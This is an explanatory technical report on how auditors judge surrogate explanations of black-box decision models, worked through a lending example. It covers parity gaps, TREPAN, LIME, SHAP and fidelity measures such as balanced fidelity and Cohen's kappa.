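# Fidelity requirements for explanations used to audit black-box models

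## What an auditor asks of an explanation

A black-box model is one whose outputs an outsider can observe but whose workings the outsider cannot inspect or follow. Lenders use such models to score applicants, employers to screen candidates, and welfare offices to flag claims for investigation. An audit systematically checks a model's behaviour against a standard, such as a law against discrimination. An auditor who cannot inspect the model may receive an explanation of it instead. This is often a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that is fitted to imitate the black-box model's outputs.

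*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and understandable to people. The proxy's accuracy is usually called fidelity. But a proxy can be accurate in one respect and very inaccurate in another, so auditors have to work out which respects matter for the conclusion they want to draw.

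### The parties, and a lender

The provider is the company or public body that runs the model, and it may also supply the explanation. The people affected are those whose applications or claims the model decides. Auditors vary in how independent they are of the provider. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, whom an organisation picks from its own staff; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire.

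*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini et al., 2022) describes a typical dispute. Some customers suspect that a company's model treated them unfairly, so they send an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor then demands that the company provide an interpretable model that accounts for those decisions. Because the company builds this surrogate itself, it can pick one that makes the original model look fairer than it is, a practice called fairwashing (discussed in its own section below).

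Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Its model approves 4,000 applicants from A (50%) and 600 from B (30%). Some rejected applicants in B complain. The lender keeps the model confidential and offers the auditor a small decision tree to explain how the model decides.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with the least access has only past decisions, sometimes only totals. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch childcare-allowance scandal. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud-detection algorithm using only confusion matrices, which count each kind of right and wrong decision, broken down by group. The institute had no data on individual claimants' characteristics and could not run the algorithm. Its figures still served as evidence of indirect discrimination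 in legal proceedings. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, likewise has independent auditors compare a hiring tool's selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using historical data from the tool's actual use where there is enough.

An auditor with query access can choose inputs and read the model's outputs. The auditor can therefore try hypothetical applicants and test the model before anyone deploys it. Guidotti and colleagues noted in 2018 that querying at will and working from a fixed set of records are different problems, but set the difference aside because there was too little literature on it. The difference matters a good deal for what an auditor can learn about the reasons for a model's outputs.

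Full access means access to the model itself, including its weights and internal activations. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this "white-box" access allows far more scrutiny than queries do, and that auditors should also have documentation, code and training data. Cen and Alur defend query access as a minimum, which is compatible with that position. They reason that the same training data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so only tests on the trained model give firm evidence about the system in use. They accept that queries reveal nothing about what the developers intended.

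### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes the model over all inputs, and a local one describes it around a single input. The lender's decision tree is global because anyone can run all 10,000 applicants through it. A statement that one applicant was rejected because her debts were high relative to her income is local. A global tree also yields local explanations, because each applicant follows one path from the root to a leaf and the conditions along that path are the stated reasons for the outcome. A local explanation does not yield a global one, and many of the most popular methods are local. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) points out that these methods leave the auditor with no single surrogate from which to calculate approval rates by group. Auditing group treatment is therefore much easier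 with a global explanation, though a rejected applicant usually wants a local one.

### Measuring the difference between groups

The parity gap, or demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For the lender it is

Pr(approved | A) − Pr(approved | B) = 4,000/8,000 − 600/2,000 = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20,

or 20 points. Many authors take the absolute value. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, keep the sign, because an auditor needs to know which group the model favours, and a surrogate that reversed the direction of the gap would pass a test on absolute values.

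As a definition of fairness the parity gap has well-known faults. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could close the gap by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. They also object that demographic parity can forbid a perfect predictor, if the groups really do repay at different rates. They propose two measures that take the true outcome into account:

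- Equal opportunity holds when, among the people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds adds the same condition for the people who would default.

The lender's figures show that the parity gap does not determine whether a model satisfies equalized odds. Suppose 4,000 applicants in A and 600 in B would repay, and the model approves exactly those people. It makes no mistakes and satisfies equalized odds, yet the parity gap is 20 points. Now suppose the 600 approvals in B all go to people who will default. The parity gap is still 20 points, but the model approves every good borrower in A and none in B.

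Audits of explanations rely on the parity gap mostly because the other measures need data that nobody has. The lender learns whether its 4,600 approved applicants repay, but never learns what the 5,400 others would have done. Shamsabadi and colleagues add that the auditor cannot use the model's own predictions in place of the missing outcomes, since the model itself is suspect. Dai and colleagues note that demographic parity is the only one of the usual group measures that doesn't require true outcomes. However, a 20-point gap only describes how the model treats the groups, and an auditor needs more than that to call it discrimination.

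### What decisions and group labels settle on their own

An auditor who has all 10,000 decisions and the applicants' group labels can find the parity gap by counting, and no explanation could improve on the count. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call a property "testable" if any two models that give the same output on every input must also have the same value of the property. The parity gap on a stated population is testable in this sense, so an auditor with a complete set of outputs can learn nothing more about it from the model's internals.

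When an auditor has only some of a model's outputs, access to its internals might in principle help. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this benefit. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained a second network, the probe, to estimate each classifier's parity gap from between 4 and 100 queries. They varied how much of the classifier the probe could see, from only its predictions to all its hidden layers. Seeing more of the classifier reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. These are toy classifiers with five inputs, but the explanation Goyal and colleagues offer does not depend on size. They argue that the number of outputs limits the estimate because the parity gap is a difference between two averages of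 outputs.

That limit can lead an audit to the wrong conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, with a true gap of 7 points. In samples of 1,000 people, over 10% of the estimates pointed to the wrong group as the disadvantaged one, and in samples of 500 about a quarter did. The lender's gap is larger and harder to miss, but an auditor who draws 500 of its applicants at random, about 400 from A and 100 from B, still estimates the gap with a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points either way.

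Past records reveal little about the reasons behind a score, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two imaginary lending situations. In one, the best available score combines an applicant's financial activity with a feature such as the language spoken at home, which tracks group membership and carries no other information about repayment. That score in effect profiles by group. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the best score is wealth itself. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, group labels and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only those three things must therefore give the same result for both scores, though most people would judge them differently. Adding the feature values does not distinguish the two situations either, unless the auditor also knows what the features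 mean or how they cause one another.

Querying the model works better. An auditor who suspects that the lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for group can submit the same applicant twice with only the postcode changed. Yadav and colleagues call a feature sensitive if at least one such pair gets two different decisions, and they prove that this property is testable. If the decision changes in at least 1% of possible pairs, testing about 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding an example.

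An explanation can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the model is linear, meaning it approves an applicant whenever a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. Suppose also that the provider answers each query with a counterfactual, the nearest applicant profile that would get the opposite decision. The difference between the two profiles is then proportional to the model's weights. If postcode is the same in both, its weight is zero, and the auditor has learned this from one query. This inference depends on the provider telling the truth and on the model being linear, which black-box models usually are not.

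### What the explanation is for

An auditor who has the decisions and group labels can calculate the parity gap by counting, so the gap is a poor reason to ask for an explanation. It is better to ask for one when the audit needs information that the counts leave out.

An auditor may want an explanation to show where the gap comes from. Ajarra and Basu complain that direct estimates give little insight into which parts of the population drive the bias. The lender's 20-point gap might arise evenly across all applicants or almost entirely among those with short credit histories, and the branches of a tree could show which. The auditor may also want predictions, and can use the tree to work out what the model would probably do with next month's applicants, or under a proposed change in the applicant pool, without going back to the lender for every case.

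People affected by a decision want an explanation of their own case. A rejected applicant who hopes to contest the decision has to know which fact to dispute, and she cannot learn that from a rate for her group. US law requires creditors to state their principal reasons for rejecting an applicant.

In some audits, the provider withholds the decisions or the group labels are missing. Dai and colleagues have such cases in mind when they say that people who rely on explanations may be unable to calculate fairness measures themselves. If the lender refuses to release its decisions, an auditor can recruit volunteers whose group is known, run their data through the surrogate tree, and compare the approval rates. The surrogate's outputs then replace the missing decisions, so any error in them carries over into the finding. The surrogate cannot replace missing group labels, which the auditor has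 to find elsewhere. Cen and Alur note that the New York rules forbid auditors from inferring a candidate's race or sex, so candidates who did not state theirs are left out of the comparison.

### The requirements

Shamsabadi and colleagues say an auditor should demand two things of a surrogate. It must accurately mirror the black-box model's predictions (output fidelity) and the model's fairness according to a measure fixed in advance (fairness preservation). For the lender, output fidelity means that the tree approves and rejects the same applicants as the model. Fairness preservation, with the parity gap as the measure, means that the tree's approval rates for A and B also differ by 20 points in A's favour. A tree that matched the model on all 10,000 applicants would necessarily reproduce this gap. But small trees rarely match a complicated model everywhere, and when their predictions differ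 from the model's, the auditor has to check the gap separately.

An auditor also needs an explanation to give the right reasons for a model's output. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles via Integer Programming* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between the predictions of the surrogate and the original model, from internal fidelity, which concerns how they arrive at those predictions, and warns that the first does not guarantee the second. In this report, internal fidelity means agreement between the reasons an explanation gives and what the model's output depends on. It is the hardest requirement to check. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, observes that there is usually no ground truth to compare an explanation with, because that would require knowing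 the model's internal reasoning. It also warns against judging explanations by plausibility, since an odd-looking explanation may correctly describe a flawed model.

Not every audit needs internal fidelity. An auditor who only wants to estimate approval rates for new applicants can use a tree that splits on income where the model relies on postcode, as long as the tree and the model keep giving the same answers for those applicants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that internal fidelity does matter when someone uses the explanation as evidence of why the model behaved as it did. If a rejected applicant concludes from the tree that her income was too low, when the model rejected her because of her postcode, she may spend a year raising her income, apply again from the same address, and be rejected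 again.

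## How a surrogate model is built

The builder of a surrogate trains a model in the usual way, except that the training labels are the black-box model's answers. The builder chooses a set of inputs, records the black-box model's answer to each, picks a class of simple models, fits one to the answers, limits its size, and tests it on held-out inputs. The mechanics are easy, and *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, needs only a few lines of code. A neural network labels the data, and a decision tree at most three levels deep learns those labels instead of the original ones. What the surrogate gets right depends mostly on the builder's choices, and in an audit the builder may be the provider.

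### Query points

A surrogate is most reliable where the builder has many query points. If the lender fits its tree to the 10,000 past applicants and only 30 of them are under 21, the tree can be wrong about all 30 and lose only 0.3 percentage points of overall agreement with the model. A builder with query access can add points where there are few records.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm based on this idea. Each split in a decision tree divides the examples among the branches, so an ordinary tree-building algorithm has very few examples for choosing the lowest splits. TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the current node, and queries the network for their labels. In their experiments, every split was based on at least 1,000 examples, real or artificial.

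TREPAN also chooses which part of the tree to extend. It next splits the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 20% of applicants with 90% agreement scores 0.02, so it waits behind a node that receives 5% with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. A split can be an "m-of-n" condition, such as "at least two of these three warning signs", which fits more into each node but takes longer to read. With at most 15 splits, the trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases in four datasets. They were also more accurate on the real task than trees that two other algorithms learned directly from the data.

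TREPAN draws each feature of an artificial input separately, so it can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical features of US census records and found that about 73% of the generated records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but resampling from the 150 nearest real records produced no impossible records. A small tree has few splits, so using some to imitate the model on impossible applicants leaves fewer for real ones. Unusual inputs can still be useful, such as for testing how the model would treat hypothetical applicants, but the builder should state that purpose.

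### The model's answers

The model may return a decision or a score. A decision carries less information, since approval probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "approve". How much this matters depends on the surrogate. Burger fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points on a neural network's decision boundary, using either the network's decisions or its probabilities. Close to those points, the surrogates' average squared error was practically the same, at 0.1094 with decisions and 0.1093 with probabilities. The extra detail in the probabilities probably didn't help because a logistic surrogate can only have one straight boundary.

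Fitting a surrogate to scores has a drawback when the audit is about decisions. A surrogate that fits scores well on average can still be off by a few points near the cut-off, which is enough to turn an approval into a rejection.

A surrogate must be trained on the black-box model's outputs, even when real outcomes are available. Suppose a lender's model rejects reliable borrowers from certain postcodes. A decision tree fitted to repayment records would approve those borrowers, so the auditor would think the lender's model is fairer than it is.

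### The class of simple models

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists trees, rule lists, sparse linear models and generalized additive models as the usual model classes for global surrogates. The class determines which patterns the surrogate can represent.

A sparse linear model gives each of a few features a single weight, so it cannot represent a lender that considers a short credit history only when debts are high. A decision tree can, but it turns a gradual effect into steps. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Guidotti and colleagues also describe falling rule lists, in which the rules are ordered by the probability of a given outcome, so the lender's list might begin with the applicants most likely to be rejected. Each rule is easy to read by itself, but a reader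 has to remember that the tenth rule covers only people to whom the first nine did not apply.

A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature:

output = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Here h₀ is a constant and each h is a curve that the reader can plot. The curve for age could show high risk among both the youngest and the oldest applicants, which a single weight could not. Like a linear model, this model misses the effects of combinations of features unless the builder adds terms for pairs.

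*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) tested several classes of surrogate model on the risk grades that Lending Club, an online lender, gave its loans. On a scale from 2 to 36, the typical (root mean squared) error was 3.27 for a linear model, 2.60 for an additive model and 2.48 for a random forest, which averages many trees and is too complex to read. The additive model was therefore readable and almost as accurate as the forest. Simple classes do worse when the black-box model is more complicated. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that linear models and small trees, fitted around single inputs, agreed much less with neural networks as the networks gained layers.

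### The fit, and what the size limit discards

A builder wants a surrogate that agrees with the model and is short enough to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses this as a single objective: choose the surrogate g that minimises

(disagreement between g and the model) + λ × (complexity of g),

where complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much agreement the builder will give up for simplicity. A builder can also just cap the size, as TREPAN does.

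*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that finding the best tree of a given size is computationally hard (NP-complete). Most programs therefore add one split at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that point, though exact algorithms are now practical for some problems.

Suppose the lender caps its tree at two splits. The program splits first on whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, and second on whether the credit history is shorter than two years. Each leaf predicts the model's decision for most of the applicants in it.

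| Leaf | Applicants | Model approves | Tree's decision | Disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debts above 40% of income | 4,000 | 200 | Reject | 200 |
| Lower debts, history under two years | 1,200 | 300 | Reject | 300 |
| Lower debts, longer history | 4,800 | 4,100 | Approve | 700 |

The tree agrees with the model on 8,800 of the 10,000 applicants, or 88%. It also gives a very simple explanation, which is that the lender rejects people with high debts or short histories and approves everyone else.

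But the model rejected 700 of the people in the last leaf. Suppose 600 of them live in a handful of postcodes, and the model approved only 200 of the leaf's 800 applicants from those postcodes. A third split, on postcode, would correct 600 disagreements and create 200 new ones, raising agreement to 92%, but the cap rules it out. Postcode was not chosen for the second split either, because among the applicants with lower debts it would have removed 450 disagreements, compared with 600 for credit history.

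Suppose also that half of those 800 people belong to group B, which makes up a fifth of all applicants. The cap has then removed the rule that an auditor would most want to see, even if nobody intended it to. The program ranks splits by how many disagreements they remove, so a rule that affects 8% of applicants ranks low, however important it is legally. To keep such a rule, a builder has to change the objective, for example by adding a fairness term.

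Some methods build a surrogate that reproduces the original model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a "born-again tree", the smallest single tree that gives the same output as a whole ensemble of trees on every possible input. The algorithm uses the regions into which the ensemble divides the input space, so an auditor who can only query the model cannot run it. The resulting tree may also be far too large to read.

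### Held-out points

The 88% agreement was measured on the same 10,000 applicants that the lender used to fit the tree. If the audit concerns only those past decisions, that is the right figure. If the auditor wants to predict next month's decisions, it may be too high, because a surrogate can pick up coincidences in the data used to fit it. This risk is much greater for a tree with two hundred splits than for one with two. The usual remedy is to fit the tree to, say, 8,000 applicants and measure agreement on the other 2,000.

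The choice of test points matters as much as the choice of query points. The squared error of Burger's logistic surrogates was twice as high near the input they were meant to explain as it was over all the test points. Only 4% of the test points lay that close to the input, so the error there had little effect on the overall figure.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, instead require the surrogate to match every recorded output of the model, and they revise it whenever a new output contradicts it. Their algorithm, CoBoT, maintains the surrogate as a set of rules and records the changes. This suits an audit that continues for years, since a regulator can trace each rule back to the observations behind it. However, the method assumes that the provider leaves the model unchanged, and it does not guarantee that the surrogate will match the model on untested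 inputs.

### Comparing the surrogate with real outcomes

A surrogate shows how the model treats a feature, but an auditor may also want to know whether actual outcomes justify that treatment. Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for an auditor who cannot query the model and has only a dataset of past scores and outcomes. They fit two additive models to the same people and features, a "mimic model" that predicts the black-box model's scores and an "outcome model" that predicts the actual outcomes. If necessary, they first rescale the scores to make the two models' outputs comparable. Because both models are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract one from the other feature by feature. Where the mimic model's curve for a feature lies above the outcome model's, the black-box model assigns more risk than the outcomes support. Two trees would be hard to compare this way because they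 may split on different features in a different order.

Tan and colleagues checked the method on a risk score from the Chicago police, who had said which 8 of 16 recorded features the score used. The mimic model gave no importance to the other 8, which included race and sex. They then applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The number of prior offences had very similar effects in the mimic and outcome models, but COMPAS scores implied higher risk for African Americans, and lower risk for white defendants, than the outcomes did. Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

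A further weakness of the COMPAS result is that none of the mimic models, including a random forest, came much closer than two points to the real score on its ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked a feature that COMPAS uses. If that feature also helps to predict reoffending, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people, so they tested whether the errors were correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. A missing feature correlated with race could account for some of the apparent effect of race.

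In the lender's case, a more basic obstacle is that only approved applicants have repayment records, so an auditor could fit the outcome model only to them. The auditor would learn little from the comparison about the rejected applicants, who are the ones complaining.

### Local surrogates: LIME

A simple model that fails over the whole population may still work around one applicant. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is the best-known way to build such a local surrogate. For an input x it chooses the explanation

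ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

- f is the black-box model, and f(z) is its output for an input z, typically a probability.
- G is the class of simple models, usually linear ones, and g is a candidate from it.
- πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from x. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
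- L is the weighted disagreement, the sum of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over the sampled points. Here z′ is a simplified version of z that people can read, such as a list of which words a text contains.
- Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. In the linear version it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so it acts as a hard cap.

The program generates variations on x, queries the model for each, and fits a weighted regression. With K = 2, a rejected applicant might learn that her debts and her short credit history counted most against her. If her postcode came third, the cap would keep it out of the explanation, as it did in the lender's tree.

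Whoever builds the surrogate also chooses the width of the neighbourhood, σ. A large σ gives weight to people quite unlike the applicant, x, while a small one leaves few points with any weight. Ribeiro and colleagues also admit that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest reporting an estimate of the fit alongside the explanation.

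The way LIME samples its variations can change the stated reasons. Burger compared LIME's own sampling with resampling from nearby real records for 250 inputs from census data. The most important feature differed in 90% of cases, and LIME's own sampling gave a worse fit to the model on nearby real people. The two procedures differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate a cause. Drawing a second sample from the same nearby records also changed the top feature in 8% of cases, with almost no change in the fit. A rejected applicant could therefore get a different main reason if the lender generated the explanation again.

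### SHAP, and why its numbers add up

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature a number φᵢ, its contribution to a single output. The contributions satisfy

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

where φ₀ is the model's average output and M is the number of features.

SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known. Once every feature is known, the expected output is f(x), so the changes add up to f(x) minus the average output. The individual changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The total is the same for every order, so the averaged contributions also add up to f(x) minus the average output.

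In a simplified example, a lender's model uses only debts and postcode, and its average score is 0.46. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.16 given her debts alone, 0.26 given her postcode alone, and 0.06 given both. If debts are added first, they contribute −0.30 and postcode contributes −0.10. If postcode is added first, each contributes −0.20. Averaging the two orders gives −0.25 for debts and −0.15 for postcode, and 0.46 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.06, her actual score.

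Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions has this additive property and two other reasonable ones: missing features get zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. They also showed that LIME's regression produces the same contributions if the builder replaces its distance weights with particular weights from game theory and drops the complexity penalty.

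The exact sum in SHAP follows from its definition, so it does not prove that the explanation is correct. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, object that SHAP never leaves a visible unexplained remainder, because it divides the effects of feature combinations among the individual features. They prefer a decomposition that does.

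The contributions also depend on how "expected output" is defined when a feature is unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two common definitions. One fills in the unknown features with values from a reference population, regardless of the known features. The other averages over people who share the applicant's known features. Contributions add up exactly under both definitions, but the two agree in general only when features are independent, and income and postcode rarely are. Under the second definition, postcode can receive a contribution even if the model ignores it, because it helps to predict income.

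### Language models that write the surrogate

By late 2026 a language model could carry out most of the procedure. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra could send any inputs through a calculation tool, and had to return a formula made of linear terms, terms that start to count above a threshold, and products of two features. A typical run took 16 minutes. On held-out patients the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs (measured by R²), compared with 95.9% for a surrogate that a human analyst had specified.

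The comparison favors the language model, because its formulas had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. The prompt let the language model use as many terms as it needed, so the experiment doesn't show whose formulas would do better at equal length. Few auditors could read a formula with 128 terms, although a program can evaluate it easily.

GPT-6 Astra also listed faults in the models. Liu and Yang had planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. However, of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but small. A script they had written to detect the three kinds of flaw found all 24. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), their earlier study of simulated networks, found that language models with a calculation tool did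 as well through queries as when they could see the network's weights, and about as well as good scripts. Query access may therefore be enough for writing a surrogate.

Pan and colleagues used a small language model, with two billion parameters, as the surrogate. They trained it to reproduce a statistical model's estimates for individual students and to explain each estimate in prose. It lost almost no accuracy when it learned from accurate estimates, but when given noisy estimates, it reproduced the errors in equally fluent prose. An auditor therefore cannot judge such a surrogate by how well it writes, or by reading its parameters. Pan and colleagues instead check each written explanation against the numerical decomposition it is supposed to describe, and 98.8% of the explanations passed on real student data.

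When the black-box model is a language model, the builder must also decide what the surrogate takes as input. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) uses clinical measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol. *Learning to Explain* (2025) works with free text, which has no ready-made input variables, so it compares each new text with a set of typical sentences.

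## Agreement with the model's outputs

Output fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. When the outputs are decisions, the usual measure is the share that match. Craven and Shavlik used it for TREPAN's trees in 1996, and Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, use it too. For a model f, a surrogate g and n inputs, it is

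output fidelity = (number of inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) / n.

The lender's two-split tree scores 8,800/10,000, or 88%. The formula doesn't use real outcomes, so a surrogate that copies all of the model's outputs, including its mistakes, gets a perfect score.

Of the 1,200 people on whom the tree and the model disagree, the tree rejects 500 whom the model approves and approves 700 whom the model rejects. The formula counts both kinds of disagreement equally, but an auditor looking into unfair rejections should worry more about the 700, because nothing in the tree's output shows that the lender turned them down.

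### Lopsided decisions

High agreement means little if the model nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose the lender also offers a premium loan, and its model for that loan rejects 95% of 10,000 applicants. A surrogate that always answers "reject" agrees with the model 95% of the time but doesn't help explain why 500 people got the loan. Suppose a decision tree identifies 400 of those 500 approvals but also approves 400 people whom the model rejects. It disagrees with the model on 500 applicants, so its agreement is also 95%.

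| Measure | Always "reject" | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on all 10,000 applicants | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement on the model's 500 approvals | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement on the model's 9,500 rejections | 100% | 96% |
| Balanced fidelity | 50% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The second and third rows give fidelity by class. Moradi and Samwald (2020) calculate this for imbalanced data in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*. According to an online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the classes can come from either the true labels or the model's outputs. The lender has true labels only for approved applicants, so it has to use the model's outputs.

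Balanced fidelity is the average of the fidelity figures for the two classes. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses it for scorecards that explain why an image classifier labels a photo as, say, a school bus. Very few random photos show a school bus, so a scorecard that always answered "no" would agree with the classifier on almost all of them.

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement with what chance would produce:

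κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the surrogate and the model approved applicants independently, each at its own rate. The model approves 5% of applicants and the surrogate 8%, so p_e = 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.878. With p_o = 0.95, κ = (0.95 − 0.878)/(1 − 0.878) = 0.59.

Kappa can reverse a ranking based on percent agreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automated judges of language models' reasoning. The judges agreed on 82.3% of one set of cases, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% of another, with a higher kappa of 0.42.

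*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.8, among other conditions, to accept a simple rule as a faithful surrogate. The lender's original tree would narrowly fail, because its 88% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.76. The 0.8 threshold is only a convention, though. It is more useful for an auditor to ask for the four underlying counts (the number of cases with each combination of approval and rejection by the model and the surrogate), since all the measures in the table can be calculated from them.

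### Scores

If the model returns a score, exact matches are rare and the auditor has to measure distance. The mean absolute difference is the average of |g(x) − f(x)|, in the units of the score. The other common measure is

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the model perfectly. Zero means it does no better than giving everyone the model's average score, and a negative value means it does worse. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports values between 0.81 and 0.95 for surrogates of a neural network that marks writing. The surrogates, and any explanations based on them, therefore don't account for 5% to 19% of the variation in the network's marks.

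R² depends on both the surrogate's errors and how much the model's scores vary. Suppose a surrogate's typical (root mean squared) error is 0.05. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across all applicants, R² is 0.94. Among borderline applicants, whose scores might have a standard deviation of 0.06, the same errors give an R² of 0.31. An error of 0.05 is also most likely to change the decision for these borderline applicants.

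Some researchers use the squared correlation, r², instead. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use it in *Surrogate Fidelity* because they want to know whether findings about one language model carry over to another. r² is a poor choice for a lender's surrogate because it ignores constant errors. A surrogate that scored every applicant 0.10 too low would have a perfect r², but it would reject everyone whose true score was less than 0.10 above the cut-off.

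Chlenski and colleagues also found a problem similar to that of lopsided decisions when they compared the confidence of two models, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, on true-or-false questions. The r² was 0.66 over all the questions, but it fell to 0.42 and 0.35 when they split the questions by correct answer. Much of the overall agreement was about which answer to give. A surrogate for the lender's model could likewise get a good R² by separating clear approvals from clear rejections, while ranking people badly within each group.

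"Fidelity" can refer to different formulas. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) divides each difference between two outputs by the larger one, so 0.01 against 0.02 counts as the same error as 0.40 against 0.80. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average loss, so lower values are better. If a provider reports a fidelity of 0.05, the auditor has to ask which formula the provider used.

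### The inputs behind the figure

Burger defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs, and shows that the overall error is the average of the errors in each region, weighted by each region's share of the inputs. The lender's tree agrees with the model on 95% of applicants with high debts, 75% of those with lower debts and a short credit history, and 85% of the rest. Those groups make up 40%, 12% and 48% of applicants, which gives the overall 88%. If next month's shares were 20%, 40% and 40%, fidelity would fall to 83%, even if the model and the tree stayed the same.

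Johansson and colleagues therefore estimate fidelity separately for each leaf of a tree, using cases held out of the tree's training, and give an interval for each estimate. An applicant whom the tree rejects for a short credit history would learn that the tree matches the model for only about three in four people in her leaf. Fidelity can still be much lower for some of the applicants in a leaf. The last leaf includes 800 applicants from the disfavoured postcodes. The tree approves all of them and the model approves 200, so fidelity for this group is 25%.

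Easy test cases also inflate measured fidelity. Tredowicz and colleagues' surrogates had a balanced fidelity of about 99% when most of the test images were random photos. When the negative examples came from the five classes most similar to the target, fidelity dropped to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. An auditor who tests the lender's tree mostly on people with excellent or terrible credit should expect similarly inflated fidelity.

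A surrogate may perform poorly on inputs from the people an audit is most concerned with. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 on that range but only 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth.

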